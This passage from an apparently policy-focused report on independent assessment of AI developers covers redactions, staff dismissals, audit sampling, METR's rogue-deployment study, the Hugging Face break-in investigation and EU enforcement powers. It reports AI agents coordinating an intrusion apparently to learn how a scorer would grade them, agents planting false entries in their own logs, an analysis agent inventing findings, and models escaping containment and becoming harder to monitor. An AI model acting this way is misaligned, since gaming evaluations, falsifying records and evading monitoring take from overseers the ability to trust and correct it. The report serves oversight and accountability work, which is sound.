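### Redaction and attestation

Even after an assessor has seen the evidence, the developer may review what it publishes. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, while OpenAI can read it in advance and request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". That phrase could cover nearly everything Transluce learns at OpenAI, so Transluce's protection against heavy redaction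 depends mainly on how often OpenAI makes such requests. Anthropic limits redactions to a list of narrow categories, so its assessors depend less on the developer's goodwill.

Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Suppose it found that an internal model often deceived the people using it, while the released models did not. Its public report could describe only the released models, and readers might be reassured. After the July break-in, this is a large gap. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so directors would hear about the internal model from someone other than OpenAI's managers.

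An attestation is a developer's formal statement that a fact is true, and it is used for things that assessors learn in conversation. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks, Apollo cannot publish this on the engineer's word. It must either get an attestation from OpenAI or establish the fact independently, such as from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

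This rule is defensible because engineers can be wrong about systems they don't run, and a formal statement commits the company in a way that an informal remark does not. But the rule also gives OpenAI a say over the testimony most likely to embarrass it, and OpenAI learns from each request for attestation what somebody has said. If the company approved only five people to speak to Apollo and two of them work on monitors, it could quickly guess who mentioned the missing fortnight. Assessors can reduce this risk by looking for a written record first and by requesting attestations in batches that cover several subjects.

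Developers may also want time to fix problems before assessors publish them. In September OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include time to fix findings before they become public. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* likewise has a protocol for "responsible disclosure periods". The practice comes from cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a security flaw in a program tells the manufacturer first so that criminals cannot use it. Delay makes sense for a method of getting past a biology filter, but much less for a finding that staff skipped a test, which nobody can exploit. An agreement can therefore limit the delay to faults that attackers could use, and set a maximum number of days.

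### The October dismissals

Rules about whom staff may talk to work only if staff feel safe talking. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its inquiry.

OpenAI says the three broke its rules on confidential information. In its first statement, it cited an internal investigation that found they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports an allegation that they shared confidential material with an outside safety organisation.

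The three dismissed researchers give a different account. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that the only reason a manager gave for his dismissal was the way he communicated with METR, and that the manager provided no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes OpenAI really dismissed him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what agents think.

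In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership published on 8 October, they warned that the company's communications about the dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside assessors. OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces the reply, in which OpenAI also agrees with the letter about preserving people's ability to monitor models and says it forgives good-faith mistakes.

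Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI has published no evidence, which is normal for an employment dispute, and it may know things that the three left out. The two accounts overlap more than the angry tone suggests, since both concern information that passed, or might have passed, between OpenAI's staff and outside safety groups. The two sides disagree about whether anyone broke a rule, and whether that was the real reason.

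The uncertainty may harm other employees more than either version would. If OpenAI had explained exactly what the three disclosed, they would know what to avoid. As it is, an engineer who gets a question from Apollo has to guess which answer might get them fired. Wang described the message to staff as "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". So far the evidence for a chilling effect comes from the three, who have a stake in the dispute but also know their former colleagues. The fear expressed in the letter, that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, has not come true. METR was among the assessors OpenAI named in November, though with a narrower task than METR wanted.

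Whistleblower protections do not fully solve the problem. Those in the EU's Code of Practice, for instance, cover people who inform the authorities, but METR and Apollo are private organisations. An access agreement can fill part of the gap by listing in writing the subjects employees may discuss, promising not to punish honest mistakes made in discussing them, and allowing private interviews. In a proposal published on 14 October, METR asked all developers to allow such interviews.

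### Disclosing what assessors did not see

Assessors will rarely get everything they ask for, so they need a way to tell readers what is missing without revealing secrets. Transluce has promised to publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It will also describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum conditions for evaluators, so readers can compare its report with others that use the same standard.

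In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to indicate each place where confidential material influenced a conclusion, and includes a section on redaction decisions. Readers can then tell which conclusions anyone could check and which depend on trusting METR. METR has also said that its report on the embedded work at Anthropic will openly describe its scope, access and other limitations, according to a Reuters story that NDTV carried.

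Even a report that clearly marks its redactions can tell readers little. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR had about 11 weeks of internal data for its November study of acceleration at Anthropic, which was separate from the embedded work, but that redactions limited how it could communicate its more detailed estimates. In such cases an assessor can at least state which way the missing evidence points. For example, it can tell readers that the redacted figures made it more confident, which is useful to them and reveals no trade secret.

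A disclosure about limited access is useful when it is specific. Suppose an assessor asks for the monitoring records of 12 training runs and receives nine. The assessor could truthfully write "Our access was subject to some limitations", but readers would learn almost nothing from it. If the assessor instead writes "We did not see the records of three of the 12 runs, so we cannot say whether models tried to escape during them", readers can judge how much the gap matters, and a regulator or director knows exactly what to ask the company.

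But the assessor can write that sentence only if it knows there were 12 runs. If the developer mentions nine and supplies nine, the assessor will report that its access was complete. Before the work begins, assessors should therefore ask the developer to attest to a full list of its models, training runs and monitoring systems for the period. Any omission discovered later would then be a false statement by the company, not just something the assessor hadn't asked about.

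## Carrying out an assessment and reaching a finding

Once a developer has listed its models, training runs and monitoring systems, the assessor must decide which to examine and what would count as a fault. The remaining steps follow much the same order whether the assessment takes a week or a year.

### From the question to the report

Suppose a company's safety framework forbids its AI agents to use any password that a person has not given them for the task. An agent that finds an employee's password in a shared file, for example, must not use it. An assessor has six weeks to find out whether the agents followed this rule from July to September. The agents carried out 100,000 tasks in those three months, and the company says it has a log of each one.

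The assessor and the company begin by writing down the question, the period covered and the definition of a breach. The question should have a yes or no answer, such as "Did any agent use a password that nobody had given it?", because they could still be arguing at the end over one as vague as "Are the agents safe?" They should also agree at the start how serious a breach must be to affect the overall grade. They should choose the dates carefully, because a company that had trouble in June would benefit from a period that starts in July.

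Next, the assessor collects the logs, the records of who received which password, the alerts and any incident reports. To check that the logs are complete, the assessor compares them with a record that another department keeps. For example, if the company's computing bills show 104,000 tasks but there are only 100,000 logs, the assessor should ask about the missing 4,000 before reading the rest. The assessor should also find out who could have edited or deleted a log.

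Logs cover only what has already happened, so the assessor also tests whether the controls would work in a new situation. In this case, the assessor could leave a harmless marked password in a shared file, use it late on a Sunday, and see how long the engineer on duty takes to respond to the alert. METR has done longer tests of this kind. Its *Updates* lists a three-week attack by a METR staff member on parts of Anthropic's monitoring, and a three-week exercise at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. Both uncovered new weaknesses.

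Interviews can show where daily practice differs from the written procedure. "What do you do when an agent gets stuck because it lacks a password?" is a better question than "Do you follow the password policy?", because nearly everybody will answer yes to the second. If an engineer mentions older computers that her team uses for urgent jobs, and their logs are not among the 100,000, the assessor has to ask for those logs.

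By this stage the assessor probably has an opinion, and should spend some of the remaining time trying to prove it wrong. If the agents seem well behaved, the best places to look for problems are the longest tasks, tasks that ended abruptly, and work from the week before a launch. If a log seems to contain a breach, the assessor should look for an innocent explanation.

Suppose this search turns up five apparent breaches. The company reads a draft of the report to correct factual errors, and shows that in two cases an employee had supplied the password in a chat message missing from the log. The assessor checks the times of the messages and drops both cases. The company also asks the assessor to call the other three "isolated anomalies". The assessor refuses, because that would change the judgement without correcting any fact. If the assessor keeps a list of the changes the company requested,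 readers can see how far the company influenced the report.

The company broke its rule at least three times. To grade the finding, the assessor considers how much harm each breach could have done, and whether a control or only luck prevented that harm. An agent that opened an empty test account did less damage than one that reached customers' medical records, though both broke the same rule.

Finally, the assessor states what the assessment did not cover. In this example, that might include the older computers' July logs, which the company had deleted, and whether the password rule is strict enough. This statement belongs beside the finding because many people who read a summary never reach the appendix.

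### What a clean sample proves

The assessor found the three breaches by searching the most suspicious logs, so they prove that breaches happened but not how common they were. Estimating the rate takes a random sample, because reading all 100,000 logs at ten minutes each would take one person about eight years.

If the assessor draws 300 logs at random and finds no breach, they can state with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of all the logs contain one. This is because if 1% did, the chance of drawing 300 clean logs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at higher rates it would be lower. Dividing three by the number of logs in the clean sample gives the same limit (3 ÷ 300 = 1%). If there are 100,000 logs in total, up to about 1,000 of them could still contain a breach.

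This assumes that the assessor recognises every breach. If the assessor recognises only half of them, the limit doubles to about 2%.

| Logs in the random sample | Breaches found | Share of breaches the reviewer notices | 95% upper limit | Breaches that could exist among 100,000 logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | All | About 1% | About 1,000 |
| 300 | 0 | Half | About 2% | About 2,000 |
| 300 | 1 | All | About 1.6% | About 1,600 |
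| 3,000 | 0 | All | About 0.1% | About 100 |
| 6,000 | 0 | Half | About 0.1% | About 100 |

An assessor can estimate the reviewer's detection rate by asking a colleague to slip invented logs containing known breaches into the pile. If the reviewer catches 10 out of 20, the rate is roughly half. Lowering the limit takes much more review time. At ten minutes each, 300 logs take 50 hours and 3,000 take 500 hours, which is more than 12 working weeks for one person.

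These figures assume that every log has the same chance of selection, so they don't hold if the developer picks the sample. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 logs contain a breach. The chance that 300 random logs would all be clean is about one in five million, but a developer that knew where the breaches were could easily supply 300 clean ones. An honest developer can also bias the sample by choosing complete, tidy logs from well-run projects, because the tasks that crashed or ran for days may be the ones that went wrong. The assessor should therefore get a numbered list of all the logs, check the total, and draw numbers at random without telling the developer in advance.

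Even a perfect random sample describes only the logs on that list. If the company gives its agents a new model in October, the assessor knows very little about how often those agents will break the rule in November.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In early 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March, and METR published its Frontier Risk Report on 19 May.

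Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning. The companies also shared confidential information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast it was improving. METR ran its own tests on these models and on public ones. It also used the companies' system cards and the results of the three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring.

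METR sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). It concluded that the agents "plausibly" had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand strong security measures. Separating the three helps readers see which reason for reassurance is likely to fail first. Here it was the agents' limited ability, which METR expected to change substantially within months. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

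METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its confidential information could be made public. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need any company's approval. It sent the four companies a draft a week before publication and made small changes in response to their comments. This arrangement gave METR considerably more independence than earlier agreements, which had required it to submit some of its evaluation reports for approval.

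The pilot still had weaknesses, most of which METR listed itself. The companies could redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also leave without public notice before approving the use of its information. The report covers four companies, and readers cannot tell whether a fifth dropped out after seeing its private results. METR also admitted that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not need for the main assessment.

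These terms probably helped persuade four competitors to join an untried exercise. They would be harder to justify in a regular inspection, because the companies with the worst results have the most reason to leave. METR itself wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

METR's choice to assess whole companies over a fixed period is the part most worth keeping. In a progress report for its supporters, METR (2026) argued that repeating such assessments periodically is much more promising for addressing risks from misaligned AI than examining one model at its public release. By then, a company's staff may already have used the model for months.

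### Investigating the Hugging Face break-in

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in had a narrower scope and took six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes its methods and limits in detail.

On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test they were taking had contributed. OpenAI proposed the last question. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether similar incidents had happened before, how well the safeguards worked, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would be enough. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that an investigation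 covering root causes as well could take weeks or months, and thinks narrower ones can give the public basic facts sooner.

The investigation also shows why it matters who picks the sample. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts (records of what agents did and thought), which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. These helped the investigators reconstruct the attack, but would mostly have left out agents that took no part in it. After the investigators pointed out that their data was incomplete, OpenAI ran a simpler search for every agent that had used the main unauthorised message board, which produced 1,196 transcripts. Allowing for overlap, the investigators had about 1,300 in all.

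The investigators then checked the transcripts against a separate record, the board itself. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A sample of 100 can support that claim but not a much stronger one, because even if they had traced every message, up to about 3% of the activity could have come from agents outside the collection.

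Another estimate used a smaller sample of 30 agents chosen at random. Nine of them (30%) had at some point taken on work that came, directly or through others, from one leading agent. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%.

Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long. The AI agents that read them for the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could and found that one agent had overlooked a large amount of data while making a chart, and that another had invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

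The agents doing the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, which could make their account too charitable. They saw no specific case of the model lying but could not rule it out. A model from another developer could have repeated part of the work, though OpenAI might not have wanted a competitor's model to read its confidential records.

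The investigators also had no access to the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI had shut down after the incident. Some agents had planted false entries in their own records, which the investigators found in about 7% of the transcripts. All were small and easy to spot, but the investigators might have missed more skilful ones.

Interviews with nine OpenAI researchers filled some of the gaps and corrected mistakes. The investigators had thought, for example, that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of a project. On their third visit they learned that it was part of an agent's name.

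They concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 of them had joined the attack, apparently to find out how an automatic scorer would mark their work. The evidence that the agents cooperated is strong, because tens of thousands of their messages survive. The account of their motives is less certain because it relies more on the AI agents' reading of long passages of reasoning.

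OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, whereas the private report had more than 100. The investigators stated at the top of the published version that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They admitted that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their findings. Mother Jones correctly called the work "not exactly a complete study", and the investigators themselves described it as brief and preliminary.

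### Measuring the pace of development at Anthropic

METR had far more time, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, for its study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and efficiency, internal surveys, and records of how much code staff had written. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff on topics agreed in advance. Two Anthropic specialists in measuring the acceleration met frequently with METR's team. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

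METR's main measure was an index that Anthropic uses to combine many test results into one number. Since October 2025 the index had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate of a doubling, with a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times, applies only to "well-specified tasks". Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the index may mislead because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check, which could exaggerate real improvement, and because growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR could also have underestimated the acceleration if further automation of research speeds up progress again.

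The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because its inside access let it include models that Anthropic had not yet released. An outsider working from public models would probably have found a smaller change.

METR was less certain about the cause. It was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Its best guess was that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it was very uncertain about that number. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR considered these polls very weak evidence because people had answered quickly and because gains for individuals do not translate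 directly into gains for the company. For example, an engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait a week for an experiment to finish.

METR's team did not fully agree on the result, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR also reviewed the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to ETV Bharat.

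Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted parts of the full report, which ran to about 100 pages. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

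Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of helping others go faster. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said the company was still weighing the arguments.

His safety argument is good, since a research method that doubles one company's speed could do the same for its rivals. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell which reason applied to which passage. The argument does not justify keeping the full report from everyone, because a government institute or a second assessor could read it in confidence and state publicly whether the evidence supports METR's conclusion. Mowshowitz goes further and backs a suggestion that Congress subpoena the report.

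He also takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published part. That may be right, but Infobae notes that researchers at both METR and Anthropic have doubts about how to interpret that evidence. Another reader might therefore reach a different estimate from the same pages.

### Compliance, safety and insufficient evidence

An assessor can reach three kinds of conclusion that are easy to confuse in a short summary. The table applies them to the company with the password rule.

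| Finding | What the assessor concludes | What it leaves open | A headline that gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | The company's agents kept to the password rule | Whether the rule is strict enough | "Auditor declares AI agents safe" |
| Adequate safety | The risk that agents will misuse passwords is acceptably low for the work they do now | Whether this will still be true with a new model or new tasks | "AI agents pose no risk" |
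| Insufficient evidence | Too many logs are missing to answer the question | Whether the agents broke the rule | "Auditor finds no sign of wrongdoing", or "Auditor finds AI agents unsafe" |

Findings about compliance, risk and the quality of evidence can differ. A company can break a strict rule without putting anybody at risk, or reach a correct conclusion from poor evidence. METR reviewed Anthropic's February argument about automated research and found the evidence inadequate, but agreed on other grounds that the risk was very low.

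An assessor may prefer a finding of insufficient evidence to accusing a client, and a company that expects a bad result may prefer it to handing over its records. They can prevent this misuse of the finding when they set the criteria at the start, for example by agreeing that the company fails if more than 1% of its logs are missing without a good reason.

News coverage can drop the qualifications from an assessment's findings. In November The Indian Express summed up one of METR's results as "No bottlenecks", meaning that nothing would prevent Anthropic from continuing to speed up. METR had written only that it "did not see evidence" of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, and that it was not confident in this assessment because its understanding had changed several times. The newspaper quoted METR's more careful wording directly underneath, but anyone who read only the label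 would have thought METR had firmly concluded that there were no bottlenecks.

METR concluded in its Frontier Risk Report that, in February and March, AI models "plausibly had" the means, motive and opportunity to start minimal rogue deployments at all four companies. Wiblin (2026), in *Landmark new METR report*, summarised this conclusion as saying that the models "now have" them. Omitting "plausibly" presents a possibility that METR took seriously as an established fact about the models' motives and capabilities.

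Assessors cannot control headlines, but if they put the main limitation in the same sentence as the result, a journalist who quotes that sentence will report both. In the password example, the assessor might write, "We found no breach in 300 randomly chosen logs, but up to about 1,000 of the 100,000 could contain one."

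## How public authorities check AI developers

An outside assessor can report that a developer withheld records of its training runs, but it cannot force the developer to hand them over. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand such records from any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. Acting through its AI Office, it can also order a company to open a model to inspection or, in the most serious cases, to withdraw it. Britain and the United States rely more on consent. Their testing institutes employ specialists in advanced AI but see new models only with the developers' permission.

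### The AI Office's powers

| Step | What triggers it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Informal dialogue | A question about how the developer meets its duties | Nothing by law; most explain their practice, and some change it |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission needs evidence of compliance, or its scientific panel asks it to get some | Supply the documents the AI Act requires, and anything else needed to judge compliance |
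| Evaluation (Article 92) | The information is insufficient, or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk | Give officials or their experts access to the model |
| Required measures (Article 93) | The developer has broken its duties, or an evaluation raises serious concern | Correct the breach, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach, including a refusal to cooperate with the earlier steps | Pay up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

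The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the office's first choice, with formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. The office had held such talks for a year before it could penalise anyone. They are quick, and a company may admit a weakness in conversation that its lawyers would keep out of a formal reply. But the company decides what to share. In May 2026 a Commission spokesman said that OpenAI had offered access voluntarily, while talks with Anthropic had not reached a stage where he could speculate about access, according to KFGO.

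When the European Commission requests information from an AI company, it chooses what to ask. It must state its legal basis and purpose, the information the company has to provide, and a deadline, as the Commission's *Article 91* explains. It can ask for more than the paperwork the AI Act requires, because the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information* covers "any additional information" necessary for assessing compliance. Under that wording, the Commission could probably ask for some of the internal messages that OpenAI keeps from its outside assessors, if it could explain why it needed them.

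If the answers are not good enough, the European Commission can examine the model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lists what the Commission may demand: source code, the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state during a test. Officials can ask for every level of access that the company gives its own employees, and for more. They can set a minimum connection speed so that the company cannot provide access too slow for testing. They can also make the company switch off any logging that would show it what they were testing.

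On paper, this goes further than the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September, and much further than what Transluce received. However, Mondaq describes powers to interview people and inspect premises only for AI systems that the office supervises, such as a chatbot sold by the company that built the underlying model. Interviews have corrected some of the worst misunderstandings in outside assessments, so officials who examine only a model and its documents could miss a good deal.

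After an evaluation, the Commission can require the developer to fix any problems found. The developer may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the developer breaks those commitments or if it closed the case based on misleading information.

If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can also order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the EU market. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach of the Act. Such an order would not stop the company from releasing the model elsewhere, and it would do little about a model that escaped during training. Officials must also learn about the danger in time, which is one reason the Code of Practice has companies submit a report on the model's risks before release.

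A fine takes longer because the Commission must first open proceedings, send the company its preliminary findings, and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The company can see the documents cited against it, with other people's business secrets removed, and a few named outside lawyers and experts can normally read the unredacted file. Limitation periods give the Commission five years to impose a penalty, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). These safeguards make it harder for officials to punish a company on weak evidence, but they also take time, so a developer may have replaced the model before anyone decides whether the developer broke the law.

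According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Illinois could fine the same company $3 million for a repeated violation.

### The scientific panel and outside experts

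The AI Act gives the office a scientific panel. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes it as 60 independent experts who advise the office and national authorities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and its members include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI. The panel can alert the office to a systemic risk and, if it gives good reasons, ask the Commission to request information from a developer. The office also has a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford.

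The Commission can appoint experts to carry out evaluations instead of using its own staff. It can appoint members of the panel directly, or choose other experts through an open call and keep a list of them for later cases. Before appointing anyone, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object, and the Commission can dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt.

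These rules would draw attention to Accenture's joint business with Anthropic. Officials would also have to weigh much smaller ties, such as METR's access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The regulation requires the Commission to take such contracts into account but does not make them an automatic bar, which would exclude most of the people who have ever tested an unreleased model.

Officials also need to know where to look. In August the office had three new channels for tips: one for complaints about AI systems, one for people who work with developers to report violations securely, and one for companies that build products on someone else's model. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had asked for a dedicated whistleblower channel a year earlier. Companies that build on a model may be particularly good sources, because they notice when the documentation is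 wrong and have a commercial reason to complain.

### The first requests for information

The office used its new powers within a month, probably sending its requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives that date, which fits the other evidence, and as a representative of model providers he was well placed to know. Mondaq gives 29 August, which is too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, which *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (AFP, 2026) places on the weekend of 29 and 30 August. The Commission confirmed the requests at a briefing on 1 September but did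 not name the companies.

Accounts also differ on how many companies the Commission wrote to. TecnoAndroid's Italian article *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying more than 30 companies "in two main areas". Mondaq applies that figure to only one of those areas, copyright and transparency. Regnier's version is closer to the source, but neither gives the number of companies that had to answer questions about safety.

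The copyright requests went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in the informal talks. These companies had to explain how they complied with EU copyright rules and supply the missing summaries. This is a sensible use of a small staff's time, since officials can check for a summary on a company's website.

The safety requests are harder to answer and to check. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* lists four subjects:

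- how the company prevents people, or other AI systems, from stealing its models
- what access it gives to outside evaluators
- what it did about the safety recommendations those evaluators made
- how it monitors the use of a model after release

The question about recommendations may produce the most useful answers because, as the Belfer Center found, companies rarely explain publicly how they responded to a serious finding. The AI Office can now ask them. If a company says it fixed a fault in March, officials can request the record of the repair, and a false answer could itself lead to a fine.

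The AI Act requires developers of very capable models only to test them, and the expectation that they use outside evaluators comes from the Code of Practice. Virkkunen has described testing by outside experts as an obligation under the Act, which slightly overstates the law. A developer that has not signed the Code could argue that its own tests were enough, though it would have to show why.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient into thinking a reply was optional. According to Mondaq, a company may leave a simple request about AI systems unanswered, but any answer it gives must be accurate. For general-purpose models, ignoring a request can lead to a fine of up to 3% of turnover, according to the same account.

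### Questions about the summer's incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before the public heard of them. Officials confirmed this on 31 July, two days before the Commission's powers took effect (Reuters, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 2026). On 6 November the office sent both companies specific questions about the incidents, Virkkunen said in Lisbon (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

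The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which of them affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. This last question mainly concerns the future, because if a developer can no longer follow its models' reasoning, its later reports to the Commission will be less reliable too.

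Virkkunen acknowledged that although companies had sent incident reports, the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought part of the reason was that developers do not always know what their own agents are doing. This is plausible, since Anthropic had been checking very little of the activity in which its own incidents happened. Even with a legal duty to report, companies cannot report incidents they never noticed, so the office also needs to ask how much of each company's activity anyone was monitoring.

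The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, about four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers, so a formal investigation was likely but not certain.

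Any such case would raise the question of whether the Act covers a model that is still being tested. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Nearly all the agents in the attack on Hugging Face ran on an internal OpenAI model, so OpenAI would have an obvious defence for those agents.

According to a European Commission official cited in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the Commission will not apply the AI Act's rules during testing, but the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official believes this happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers argue instead that the Act covers only models already on the market.

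The official's reading is awkward because it would give a developer no duty to contain a model under test until the developer had already failed to contain it. The Commission may do better with the argument Bloomberg's sources describe, that the incidents were a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 supports this argument because it requires companies with systemic-risk models to assess dangers from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Both companies already sell such models in the EU. But a company could reply that this duty begins only when the particular model is released, and no court has yet decided the point.

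Politics may also affect what the Commission does. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and a case against two of the best-known ones would probably renew that dispute.

### Testing by consent in Britain and the United States

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation belongs to NIST, the agency that wrote the AI Risk Management Framework. Both had "safety" in their names until 2025, when their governments renamed them and put more emphasis on national security.

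Both institutes work through agreements with developers. In August 2024, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the American institute access to major new models before and after release. That autumn the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and tried to get past its safeguards. They published the results in November, about a month after customers had started using the model. Anthropic could act on the findings before the launch, but the first customers had to decide whether to use the model without seeing them.

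If an institute finds a serious fault the day before a launch, it can warn the developer and hope that the developer waits. This works better than it sounds. Brundage and colleagues reported that developers have fixed faults that the institutes found. Developers also benefit, because government specialists may know about threats that private assessors are not allowed to read about, and a company would much rather hear of a weakness from these specialists than from an attacker.

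Problems arise when an institute and a developer disagree. An institute that wants to test the developer's next model has a reason to be tactful about the current one, much like a private assessor who hopes for another contract. It does not need the developer's money, which helps, but it does need the developer's goodwill. A developer can also give the institute too little time or a weaker version of the model. The institute can then refuse to draw a conclusion, but it cannot order the developer to provide more time or a stronger version.

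### Legal powers and technical staff

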